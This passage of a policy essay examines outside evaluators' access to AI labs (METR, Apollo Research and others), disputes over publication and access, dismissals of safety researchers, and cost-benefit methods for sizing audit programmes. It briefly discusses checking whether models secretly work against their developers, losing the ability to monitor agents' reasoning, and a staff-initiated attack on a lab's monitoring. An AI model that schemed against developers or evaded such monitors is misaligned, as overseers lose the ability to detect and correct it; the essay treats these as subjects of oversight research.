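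METR and Redwood changed their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They also said they worried that a damaging report might deter developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted theirs. Brundage and colleagues had warned of this kind of pressure. A legal right of access would remove much of it.

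### The September pledges

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies, with the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. A few days later, OpenAI added that evaluators should have "editorial independence". More than 200 researchers signed a letter from evaluators setting out similar minimum conditions, including protection from retaliation.

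Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. One of them said that by 8 October talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

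### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations will mainly examine alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend.

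| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team size | Six | Six | Not reported |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months | Not reported |
| Systems open to evaluators | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can use | Code, data, training results and model versions needed to check four agreed claims | METR: the largest reinforcement learning run and its monitoring records. Transluce: models and safety documents. Goodfire: the internals of models in training |
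| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Anything it considers technically infeasible, insecure or damaging to its intellectual property to share | Depends on each agreement |
| Choice of staff to interview | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR | OpenAI selects staff, and Apollo can suggest names | Transluce: researchers whom OpenAI has approved. Others: not reported |
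| Redaction | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | All plan to publish findings |
| Payment | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Anthropic gave METR access to most of its internal systems and listed the exceptions. OpenAI agreed on particular questions and provides what it thinks each one requires. If METR's staff at Anthropic notice something odd in an incident record, they can probably follow it up the same afternoon, while an evaluator at OpenAI might first have to negotiate for more access. But OpenAI's approach gives a small team a clear task, whereas six people with access to nearly everything could easily spend four months reading.

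Jacob Krell, who works for a firm that sells security services, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared its arrangement to the permanent examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but Krell points out that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of experience. Krell may have a commercial interest in this criticism, but the Hugging Face investigators had the same difficulty with far less material.

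METR's access at Anthropic has several features of an AAL-2 audit, which Brundage and colleagues expected to be feasible by the middle of 2026. Their estimate was off by only a few months if this arrangement counts as AAL-2, but the press has not reported how long it will last or how widely METR will interview staff.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of access, with only METR in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information than METR but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic says it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after its current review. Amodei's pledge of no editorial control therefore holds for METR but not yet for SecureBio. A company has reason to comment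 on a new evaluator's draft, because the evaluator may well misread its systems, but it could do so without a right to block publication.

### What evaluators can tell the public

Publication terms have varied a lot. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers approved which non-public information METR could disclose. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. In August, METR could tell readers of the Hugging Face report whether redactions had affected its conclusions. For the pilot's summary in October, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

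If a company removes a serious finding from a report, readers can't tell that anything is missing unless the evaluator is allowed to say so. Allowing evaluators to disclose that an important finding was removed lets readers know to be cautious and gives the company less reason to remove it. A company may have good reasons to redact, since a detailed account of a weak safeguard could help somebody get past it, but it can usually protect the details without hiding that it redacted something.

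Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions, but it could not publish what the engineer had said.

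This protects OpenAI from rumours and from honest mistakes by people with partial knowledge. It also makes testimony least useful when evaluators need it most, such as when nobody wrote a decision down. Letting Apollo report refusals helps somewhat, because refusing often would make a company look bad.

### The dispute over employee-like access

Critics said OpenAI's terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the evaluation team. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be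 narrower than METR had proposed in October.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving evaluators some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI also presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. The Accord sets a lower standard than Altman's because it did not say how companies should conduct independent reviews.

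Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements as voluntary work by credible evaluators but concluded that they did not meet Altman's pledge. His conclusion seems right. "Employee-like access" was always vague, since few employees at a large company can open every file, but an employee can at least start a conversation with a colleague without asking the company first.

The disagreement became public in early December, and Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) relays the exchange. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was not providing the access it had promised and had interpreted the whole evaluation as covering only part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access while talks were still going on. He said evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training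 run of its kind, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell exactly where the limit on access is.

The dispute is over reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Apollo is supposed to check four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to work secretly against their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. If Apollo sees only one stage of training, it can reject the first claim by finding a bad incentive there, but it can't confirm the claim by finding none, because the incentive could be in a stage it never saw.

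Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That would be an honest result and much better than false reassurance, but six people would have spent four months reaching it. By 5 December, Apollo's final report still had no date.

METR has published more about Anthropic. It reviewed two sections of the company's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. METR had done similar reviews before the October arrangement, so these two don't show what its new access has added.

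### Secrets and rivals

According to Reuters' sources, the companies worried that evaluators working inside their offices could take valuable proprietary information to rivals. The companies discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and preventing anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

It is reasonable to worry that evaluators with deep access could expose a developer's secrets to theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public AI models and later probed its public systems, but it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Keeping evaluators on company devices and premises makes such thefts much less damaging. Constant supervision also protects secrets, but it will probably make interviews less frank.

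A ban on working at two companies would do more harm, particularly if it applied to organisations as well as individuals. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If METR had to choose between them, one company would lose an experienced evaluator, and there are few others. METR would also be unable to notice when one company lacked a safeguard that the other had.

Some secrets also matter for safety. Anthropic keeps model architecture, the basic design of its models, off limits to METR. If a company adopted a design whose reasoning nobody can read, the public would want to know that it had lost the safeguard of reading the model's reasoning, but the company would want to hide the design from its rivals. An evaluator could perhaps report how well the monitoring works without revealing the design, but only if the company let the evaluator see enough to judge.

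Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that without agreed standards, companies' control over access gives them leverage over what evaluators report. A contract seen by Reuters bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in other industries, but the public usually has less at stake in what those contractors find.

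### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) sets out their accounts. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and never put the reason in writing. Balesni said the company told him he talked too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She said she had previously needed that access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

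Korbak believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI's research leaders said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and were not fired for raising safety concerns. The company also said that they had broken its rules more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It declined to argue the details in public, and METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

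Nothing published so far settles who is right. Companies sometimes have to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and they often have to keep the explanation vague to protect private matters. But a company that wanted to punish a critic could give the same vague explanation.

Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three warned that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They added that staff had previously been able to disagree openly and draw on the expertise of outside safety groups. Staff could be afraid to speak even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. Suppose an engineer notices that the records given to METR leave out an important week. Before October she might have mentioned it over coffee. Now she knows that a colleague lost his job after talking to METR, but not what he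 did wrong, so she may decide to say nothing.

Evaluators need such tips to decide where to look, and the inspections in Gujarat suggest that knowing where to look can matter more than the number of visits. The loss would come from staff losing trust in their employer, which differs from ordinary crowding out because these employees wanted the evaluators there.

There is little evidence that a chilling effect occurred, and most of it comes from three people describing a workplace they have left. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, notes that current employees had not commented, but they may have been following legal advice. Nobody has published a survey of staff or compared how much they told evaluators before and after.

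The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, announced five weeks later, does this for one evaluator. OpenAI lists the employees who may discuss confidential matters, and participants must record formal conversations. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. These rules protect listed employees from accidentally breaking a rule, but they give unlisted employees no private way to report a problem to Apollo. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, though it is too early to tell whether they do.

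### Cost and innovation

Apollo's six people would work about 4,000 hours in four months, or three-quarters of the hours in the earlier illustration of an eight-person audit. At the same assumed rates, their work and OpenAI's staff time would cost about $5.6 million. The real cost could be very different, because OpenAI may have to spend much more time supervising evaluators and preparing data for them. Press reports don't say whether any of the five arrangements involves a fee. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could probably work without a fee, but smaller evaluators might not be able to.

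None of the reported terms lets an evaluator hold up a training run or a release, so these arrangements should avoid the most expensive kind of delay. OpenAI kept expanding its monitoring system during the summer pilot. It says the findings helped strengthen its safeguards, which would make the pilot a small example of auditing that improved safety methods. Nobody has published a measurement of whether researchers abandoned experiments or spent less time on new ideas because evaluators were present.

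Goodfire's work may speed up development, because it will help OpenAI debug training runs and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Such help could make models safer without giving the public much independent assurance.

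The clearest loss to safety research so far came from the dismissals of Korbak and Balesni. According to a commentator quoted by Mowshowitz, the two led an influential paper on monitoring models' reasoning. Korbak had also worked directly with outside investigators. Whatever the reason for their departure, OpenAI lost both shortly before it brought in four teams of evaluators.

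## How to find the point where more auditing costs more than it gains

A regulator should keep adding or deepening audits as long as the next step gains more than it costs. Economists call the gain from one further step its marginal benefit and the cost its marginal cost, and the best level of auditing is where the two are equal. The cost includes any voluntary effort and innovation that the step drives away, as well as the money. Beyond the best level, more auditing may still find faults, but too few to justify the cost.

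Nobody knows most of these quantities for AI. Trying rough numbers is still useful because it shows which uncertainties change the answer a lot.

### What to count

The net benefit of an audit programme is:

net benefit = averted harm − direct cost − delay − crowding out − forgone innovation

All of these are yearly amounts in dollars, compared with a year without audits.

Averted harm is the reduction in expected harm to everyone, including people who have never used the developer's products. Expected harm is the sum of all possible harms, each multiplied by its probability.

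Direct cost covers fees, staff time, computing power, secure access and oversight of the auditors. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit several million dollars a year. They stress that these figures are very uncertain. The estimates probably leave out most of the developer's own staff time, which is included in the rough bill of $7.4 million for eight auditors over four months.

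The harm from delay is what users lose by getting a model or a fix later. It excludes revenue that moves to a rival. Forgone innovation is the value of inventions that never happen, not of those that arrive late.

Crowding out is the extra harm auditing causes by reducing voluntary effort and disclosure. This term is negative if safety staff welcome the auditors and tell them more than they would have told their managers.

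The same loss is easy to count twice. A researcher's week with the auditors is a direct cost, and if that week is valued by the research she would otherwise have done, that research shouldn't be counted again as forgone innovation. The estimate should also include false alarms, with needless repairs to a safe model counted as direct cost and the needless wait as delay.

The answer also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) models an insurer, a company that buys cover and that company's clients. In the model, a more precise audit was worth nothing to the insurer, because the insurer could no longer overcharge competent companies. Those companies benefited from the added precision, and their clients benefited more. An AI developer that weighs only its own losses will similarly choose too little auditing, because a disaster would mainly harm other people.

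### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's models cause an expected $1 billion of harm a year and each audit prevents 30 per cent of the remaining harm. Each audit costs $100 million, including direct costs, delay and forgone innovation. The last column adds $50 million of harm per audit from lost cooperation.

| Audit | Further harm averted | Net gain at $100 million each | Net gain with lost cooperation |
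|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300 million | $200 million | $150 million |
| 2 | $210 million | $110 million | $60 million |
| 3 | $147 million | $47 million | −$3 million |
| 4 | $103 million | $3 million | −$47 million |
| 5 | $72 million | −$28 million | −$78 million |

Four audits are worthwhile if no cooperation is lost. They avert $760 million of harm and cost $400 million, for a net benefit of $360 million. Lost cooperation reduces the number of worthwhile audits to two and the net benefit to $210 million.

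Auditing can go far beyond the best level before it becomes worse than no auditing. Nine audits at $100 million each would avert $960 million of harm and cost $900 million, but society would be $300 million worse off than with four. Total costs overtake total benefits only at the tenth audit, or at the sixth if auditing reduces cooperation. An official who shows that a programme's total benefits exceed its total costs has therefore not shown that it is the right size.

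The best number of audits depends heavily on delay. If audits caused no delay and each cost only the $7.4 million bill, eleven would be worthwhile. The best number also depends on what the auditors can see. If they all used the same limited method that can find only half the faults, the first three audits would avert $300 million, $120 million and $48 million. Two audits would then be worthwhile at $100 million each, but only one if lost cooperation is included in the cost.

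Considering only the next audit can mislead a regulator when most of the cost comes at the start. Suppose the first audit causes a one-off loss of $250 million because staff are suspicious of it. That audit then costs $350 million in total and averts $300 million, so a regulator who considered only the next audit would never begin. Yet four audits would leave society $110 million better off. Regulators should therefore compare whole programmes as well as single steps, particularly when considering a move to deeper access that requires expensive secure facilities.

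In formal models of other kinds of audit, the best level also lies between none and the maximum. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) studies people who can game an automated decision, such as a lender's scoring system. When the model includes audit costs and false accusations, welfare rises to a single peak and then falls as auditing intensifies. False alarms matter more as audits are repeated, because fewer real faults remain to be found. If a developer starts with ten serious faults, and each audit finds 30 per cent of those that remain and raises one false alarm, the first audit produces three real findings for its one false alarm. The fifth produces fewer than one on average.

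*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) simulates audits of people who can lie about themselves to get a larger payment. Higher penalties reduced the best audit rate, as Becker's theory would suggest. Raising the cost of an audit by half, from 0.6 to 0.9 in the model's units, made no visible difference to the best rate, so a rough estimate of cost may sometimes be good enough.

### Why high stakes don't make crowding out irrelevant

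The example suggests that the feelings of a few engineers can matter a lot even if AI could cause a catastrophe. Suppose the expected harm is ten times larger, at $10 billion a year, and lost cooperation also causes ten times as much harm, or $500 million per audit. Each audit still costs $100 million in other ways.

| Expected yearly harm | Best number without crowding out | Best number with crowding out |
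|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 4 | 2 |
| $10 billion | 10 | 5 |

Higher stakes justify more auditing in both columns, but crowding out still halves the best amount of auditing. When a model is more dangerous, an engineer who stops reporting strange test results leaves a bigger danger unreported. The loss from crowding out therefore grows along with the benefit of the audit, while the ordinary costs become trivial by comparison.

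In this example, a seventh audit would be unjustified however large the potential harm. It would avert 3.5 per cent of the original harm but add 5 per cent through lost cooperation, so it would make a catastrophe more likely even if it were free.

This depends on whether the lost effort was protecting people from the same disaster. If annoyed staff only stopped making a chatbot more polite, the loss would stay at $50 million when the catastrophe became ten times worse, and nine audits would be worthwhile. The experiments on crowding out didn't test which kind of effort people withdraw. The loss also probably varies from one audit to the next. If staff tolerate a few audits and then suddenly lose patience, the regulator should stop just before that point, but it probably won't know where that point is until it has passed it.

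### The break-even test for rare disasters

Analysts may be unable to estimate, even roughly, the expected harm from a catastrophe that has never happened. They then often ask how much good a rule would have to do to be worth its cost, a method called break-even analysis. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends it for financial rules whose benefits are hard to quantify. According to the National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), the White House budget office also tells American agencies to use it when they can't put a price on important benefits.

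For a disaster of known size, the calculation is:

required cut in yearly probability = yearly cost ÷ loss from the disaster

A $100 million audit programme pays for itself against a $100 billion loss if it cuts the yearly probability by at least 0.1 percentage points:

$100 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.001

American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so a $100 billion loss is equivalent to about 10,000 deaths. The required cut changes greatly with the size of the disaster:

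| Loss | Cut needed for a $100 million programme | Cut needed for a $7.4 million audit |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10 percentage points | 0.74 points |
| $100 billion | 0.1 points | 0.0074 points |
| $10 trillion | 0.001 points | 0.000074 points |

The top row shows roughly the smallest property loss that Illinois counts as catastrophic. On its own, a disaster of that size would hardly justify a $100 million programme, but it might justify a much cheaper audit.

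The yearly cost has to include delay and forgone innovation. If those came to another $200 million, the programme would have to cut the probability by 0.3 points to break even. Any increase in risk from crowding out has to be subtracted from the reduction the audits achieve. If auditors' findings lower the probability by 0.15 points but staff silence raises it by 0.05, the net reduction is 0.1 points.

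Every further step must also pass this test. A 1 per cent yearly chance of losing $100 billion is an expected harm of $1 billion, the same as in the worked example. If each $100 million audit removes 30 per cent of the remaining risk, the fourth cuts the probability by 0.103 percentage points, which reduces expected harm by $103 million, so it just passes. The fifth cuts it by 0.072 points, or $72 million, and fails.

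Break-even analysis comes from fields with the same shortage of data. In 2007 the American government wanted travellers from neighbouring countries to show particular documents at land borders, partly to stop terrorists. RAND, a research organisation, thought the data and methods for estimating the benefits were inadequate, so it used a model of terrorism risk to work out how much the rule would have to achieve to justify its cost. IADC Lexicon's *Break-even Analysis* describes a security policy that officials rejected because it would have broken even only by making attacks a hundred times less likely, which they judged implausible.

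### Whether anyone can estimate the change

No one could confirm by counting disasters that audits had cut the yearly chance of one from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. Such a cut would raise the average wait for a disaster from 500 years to 1,000, and AI models will have changed beyond recognition long before then.

Analysts can instead break the disaster into steps and estimate each one. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in any year that a capable group tries to use a model for a major attack, a 20 per cent chance that the safeguards fail, and a 50 per cent chance that the attack then succeeds:

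0.02 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.002, or 0.2 per cent

If auditing halved the chance that the safeguards fail, the total would fall to 0.1 per cent, which is the cut the programme needs. Estimating the total this way is more useful than guessing it directly, because auditors can at least test how often safeguards fail.

The weakness is that the steps affect one another. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) criticised official estimates of terrorism risk for multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequences, which usually influence each other. It found many of the department's models weak, partly because they were too complicated for anyone to check. Similarly, criminals who learned that an audit had improved one developer's safeguards might switch to another developer's model. The audit would then halve the failure rate at one company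 without halving the risk to the public.

Estimates of the starting risk also differ widely. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Its main case puts the probability of catastrophe in that period at 75 per cent, and it also tries 25, 10 and 5 per cent. These figures cover the whole period rather than a single year, but a change of 0.1 percentage points is still tiny beside the differences between them. Changing the starting probability affected the paper's risk levels much more than its comparisons between policies. Experts may likewise be able to agree on which of two audits would remove more risk, even if they disagree about how much risk there is.

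Knowing the starting risk would still help to rule out some claims about how much an audit reduces it. If the yearly chance of disaster is 10 per cent, it is easy to believe that a competent audit could cut it by 0.1 percentage points, a hundredth of the total. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the audit would have to eliminate the risk entirely for the same cut.

Even when the stakes are very high, an audit is worth its cost only if it reduces the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, using the value usually placed on a life in the United States. If the danger is spread over twenty years, that could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year on reducing it, but only if the spending is effective enough. Any realistic audit budget is far below that, so the harder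 question is whether a particular audit reduces the risk at all.

### Precaution and cost-benefit analysis

Economists use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where nobody can give reliable probabilities. Decision science has no agreed method for dealing with a possible catastrophe under deep uncertainty, according to Legal Planet's *cost benefit analysis and deep uncertainty* (2022). A regulator therefore has to choose how to handle this uncertainty.

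A regulator who relies strictly on cost-benefit analysis would want a plausible estimate that the audit passes the break-even test before requiring it. A precautionary regulator would act on weaker evidence if the possible loss were large and irreversible. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the scholar McGinnis, who opposes regulating AI for existential risks at present on cost-benefit grounds, because it would hold back great benefits. The paper replies that Sunstein, whose work critics of precaution often cite, accepts that "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense" against catastrophes of unknown probability. Sunstein would still want regulators to choose the cheapest way to achieve that margin.

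Under a British principle, companies must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which usually means taking a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) suggests using ALARP for frontier AI, because otherwise the seemingly infinite severity of extinction would make even a negligible chance of it outweigh every other consideration.

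The worked example shows how far these approaches differ. Suppose the ALARP regulator will pay up to three dollars to avert each dollar of harm, and another regulator minimises harm whatever the cost.

| Approach | Audits without crowding out | Audits with crowding out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit | 4 | 2 |
| ALARP, up to three times the benefit | 7 | 4 |
| Minimise harm at any price | No limit | 6 |

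Precaution justifies more auditing in every case, but even a regulator who ignores financial costs stops at six audits when crowding out is a problem. Crowding out makes people less safe, so a cautious regulator has as much reason to worry about it as an economist does.

### How two economists did it for coronary stents

Economists have estimated the best amount of testing for at least one product, coronary stents (small mesh tubes that doctors put into narrowed arteries). In the 2020 version of their study of medical devices, Grennan and Town weighed what longer testing taught doctors against the delay and expense it caused.

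The data covered monthly prices and purchases from 2004 to 2013 at 372 hospitals in the United States and 416 in five European countries. To sell a stent in Europe, a manufacturer had to show that it was safe and performed as intended. The FDA also required evidence that it was effective, which usually meant larger trials. Among stents with published results, a typical one had been through trials with 280 patients when it reached Europe and 1,313 when it reached the United States. European doctors had an average of 39 stents to choose from, while American doctors had 11 and waited about ten months longer for stents sold in both regions.

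Some of the stents on sale in Europe were going through American trials at the time. European doctors' use of these stents rose and became steadier, as it would if they were learning from the results. Their use of the other stents showed neither pattern. The stents in American trials were better on average from the start, but doctors seemed about equally uncertain about both groups, so the researchers attribute the difference to information from the trials. Doctors learned practically nothing from everyday use, probably because nobody systematically linked each stent to patients' outcomes.

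Grennan and Town then built a model in which doctors dislike risk and choose among stents of uncertain quality, and used it to simulate the European market with longer trials. Each extra month of testing made doctors' information more accurate, but it also delayed a new stent by a month and cost the manufacturer $1.6 million. One version of the simulation assumed that every stent still reached the market, and another assumed that manufacturers abandoned those that would no longer be profitable.

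The benefit of testing diminished much as it does in the worked example. With the same stents on the market at the same prices, the average loss from choosing one that turned out worse than expected was:

| Testing beyond the European requirement | Average loss per procedure | Reduction from the last six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | $560 | |
| 6 months | $429 | $131 |
| 12 months | $348 | $81 |
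| 18 months | $292 | $56 |
| 24 months | $252 | $40 |
| 30 months | $221 | $31 |

After allowing for delay and cost, the total benefit to patients and manufacturers was greatest when trials lasted 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required, and was 4 to 6 per cent higher than under the European rules. American requirements were statistically indistinguishable from this best length. Because Europe was also learning from American trials for free, the best length for its own trials was lower, at 6 to 13 months more than it required.

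These results depended heavily on the researchers' assumptions. If trials cost five times as much and manufacturers could drop products, the best amount of extra testing was zero. It was also close to zero if the quality of new stents was half as uncertain. When doctors learned only a fifth as much from each month of testing, extra testing was hardly worthwhile. When they learned five times as much, the best length was only 9 to 11 months, because they soon knew most of what they needed. As AI audits become more informative, the best length for them might likewise rise at first and then fall.

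If doctors could learn as much from everyday use as from trials, at no extra cost, no further testing would be needed before sale and the total benefit would rise by 15 to 18 per cent. This suggests that monitoring AI models after release could replace some testing beforehand, but only for harms that are small enough to learn from. A bad stent injures one patient at a time, so doctors can stop using it before it injures many more, but an AI catastrophe might leave no such opportunity.

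To repeat the stent study for AI, researchers would need similar models that faced different audit rules for reasons unrelated to their safety. They would also need monthly prices and usage before and after each audit report, the cost of each extra week of auditing, and an independent measure of quality to check their estimates against, like the rate of repeat operations for stents. The European data covered 109 stents over ten years, but only a few developers make frontier models, and they replace them within months.

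The biggest obstacle is that customers' choices reveal only the risks that customers care about. A doctor chooses on behalf of the patient who will bear the risk, but a company that buys a coding assistant bears hardly any of the risk that criminals will use the same model to attack a power station. Researchers could probably use the method to estimate what audits of reliability are worth to business customers, but not what audits of catastrophic risk are worth to everyone else.

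Even for stents, the study leaves out some important effects. Both regions required basic safety tests, so it couldn't measure the value of those tests. It also treated the set of inventions as fixed, so it doesn't show whether heavier testing would have discouraged companies from inventing new stents. Grennan and Town advise care in applying the results to other products.

### Signs of too much auditing

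Until better estimates exist, a regulator can watch for signs that auditing has gone too far, though each sign can also have other causes.

| Sign | How to measure it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Few new findings | Serious faults that nobody knew about, per 1,000 auditor hours | The audit is too shallow to find the rest |
| Repeated requests | Share of requests for material the developer has already given to an auditor | The earlier material is out of date |
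| Staff hours | Safety and security staff's hours per confirmed fault | The developer is preparing for its first audit |
| Release delay | Days that a finished model or repair waits only for an auditor | The developer sent its evidence late |
| Less voluntary disclosure | Problems that staff raise before anyone asks | There are fewer problems, or staff fear their employer |

A lack of new findings is the most natural sign that more auditing isn't worth the cost, but it is also the easiest to misread. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. An auditor who tested only finished models might find nothing for years, and a regulator who cut back auditing as a result would be making a mistake.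 Apollo has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells embedded evaluations, but the argument is sound.

Comparing two teams' findings can help to tell a safe company from a shallow audit. Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team finds ten serious faults, another independently finds eight, and six are the same. The estimated total is:

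10 × 8 ÷ 6 ≈ 13

Suppose two teams audit the same developer separately, one finding ten faults and the other eight, with six in common. They have found twelve different faults out of an estimated 13, so a third team would probably find little. If only two findings matched, the estimated total would be 40, with 24 still to find. Teams with the same blind spots will overlap too much and make the developer look safer than it is, so the second team should use different methods where possible. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for checking audit quality, in which a separate auditor repeats an audit with the same access.

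Staff time can limit auditing before money does. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that repeatedly reviewing the same high-risk areas can seriously disrupt technical and safety teams. That warning concerns companies' own auditors, and outside audits would add to the burden. The people who work on the riskiest systems will receive the most questions, and a company-wide average could hide how much of their time this takes. A regulator should therefore look at the twenty people who spend the most time on audits, as well as the total for all staff.

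Voluntary disclosure is harder to count, but some of it can be observed. According to METR, an Anthropic staff member initiated the three-week attack on the company's monitoring. If staff used to propose several such exercises a year and stopped after audits became heavier, that would be a worrying sign. A confidential survey could ask whether they stopped because they were tired of auditors or afraid of their managers, since lighter audits would help only if they were tired.

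Several of these signs together would be a fairly persuasive reason to stop, for example if findings per hour had halved, two different teams agreed on nearly all the faults, and researchers were spending a day a week answering questions they had already answered. None of the signs provides a numerical threshold for stopping.

### Experiments with only a few developers

Comparing companies that already receive different amounts of auditing won't show much about what more auditing gains. OpenAI's four assessors have very different amounts of time and access, which Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises, and Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators. But the companies chose how much each evaluator would get. If METR finds more faults at Anthropic than a lower-tier evaluator does, the reason could be METR's access, its skill or the subject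 it studies.

Choosing developers for heavier audits at random would solve this problem, but there are very few developers. If a regulator picked two out of five, there would be only ten possible pairs, so the chosen pair would have a one in ten chance of improving the most even if the audits had no effect.

A phased introduction yields more evidence from the same five companies. The regulator could move all of them to heavier audits, one each quarter, in random order. There are 120 possible orders, so if the audits had no effect, the chance that improvements would follow the actual order more closely than any other would be at most one in 120. Each company can also be compared with itself before and after the change, and none is treated worse permanently. An industry-wide shock, such as a new kind of model that changes how everyone works, could still blur the result.

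The regulator could also randomise audit intensity within each company. If there were ten subjects to audit, such as the security of model weights or the monitoring of internal agents, auditors could examine a random five in depth each quarter and the others lightly. Five companies would provide 200 observations in a year. These would not be fully independent, since the same managers affect every subject at a company, but they would provide much more information than five observations would.

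This second design would work best for measuring what auditors find and fix. It would miss much of the deterrence and resentment that audits cause, because a manager who knows that any subject could be audited next may behave better on all of them, and a researcher annoyed by one audit may be less helpful in the next. The phased design would measure those effects better, so a careful regulator would want to use both.

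Companies that are already expanding their evaluation programmes could start small. Anthropic's evaluators include METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and it is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). When two evaluators are ready for deeper access, the company could draw lots to decide which gets it first, then compare what each finds and how many hours of staff time each evaluation takes.

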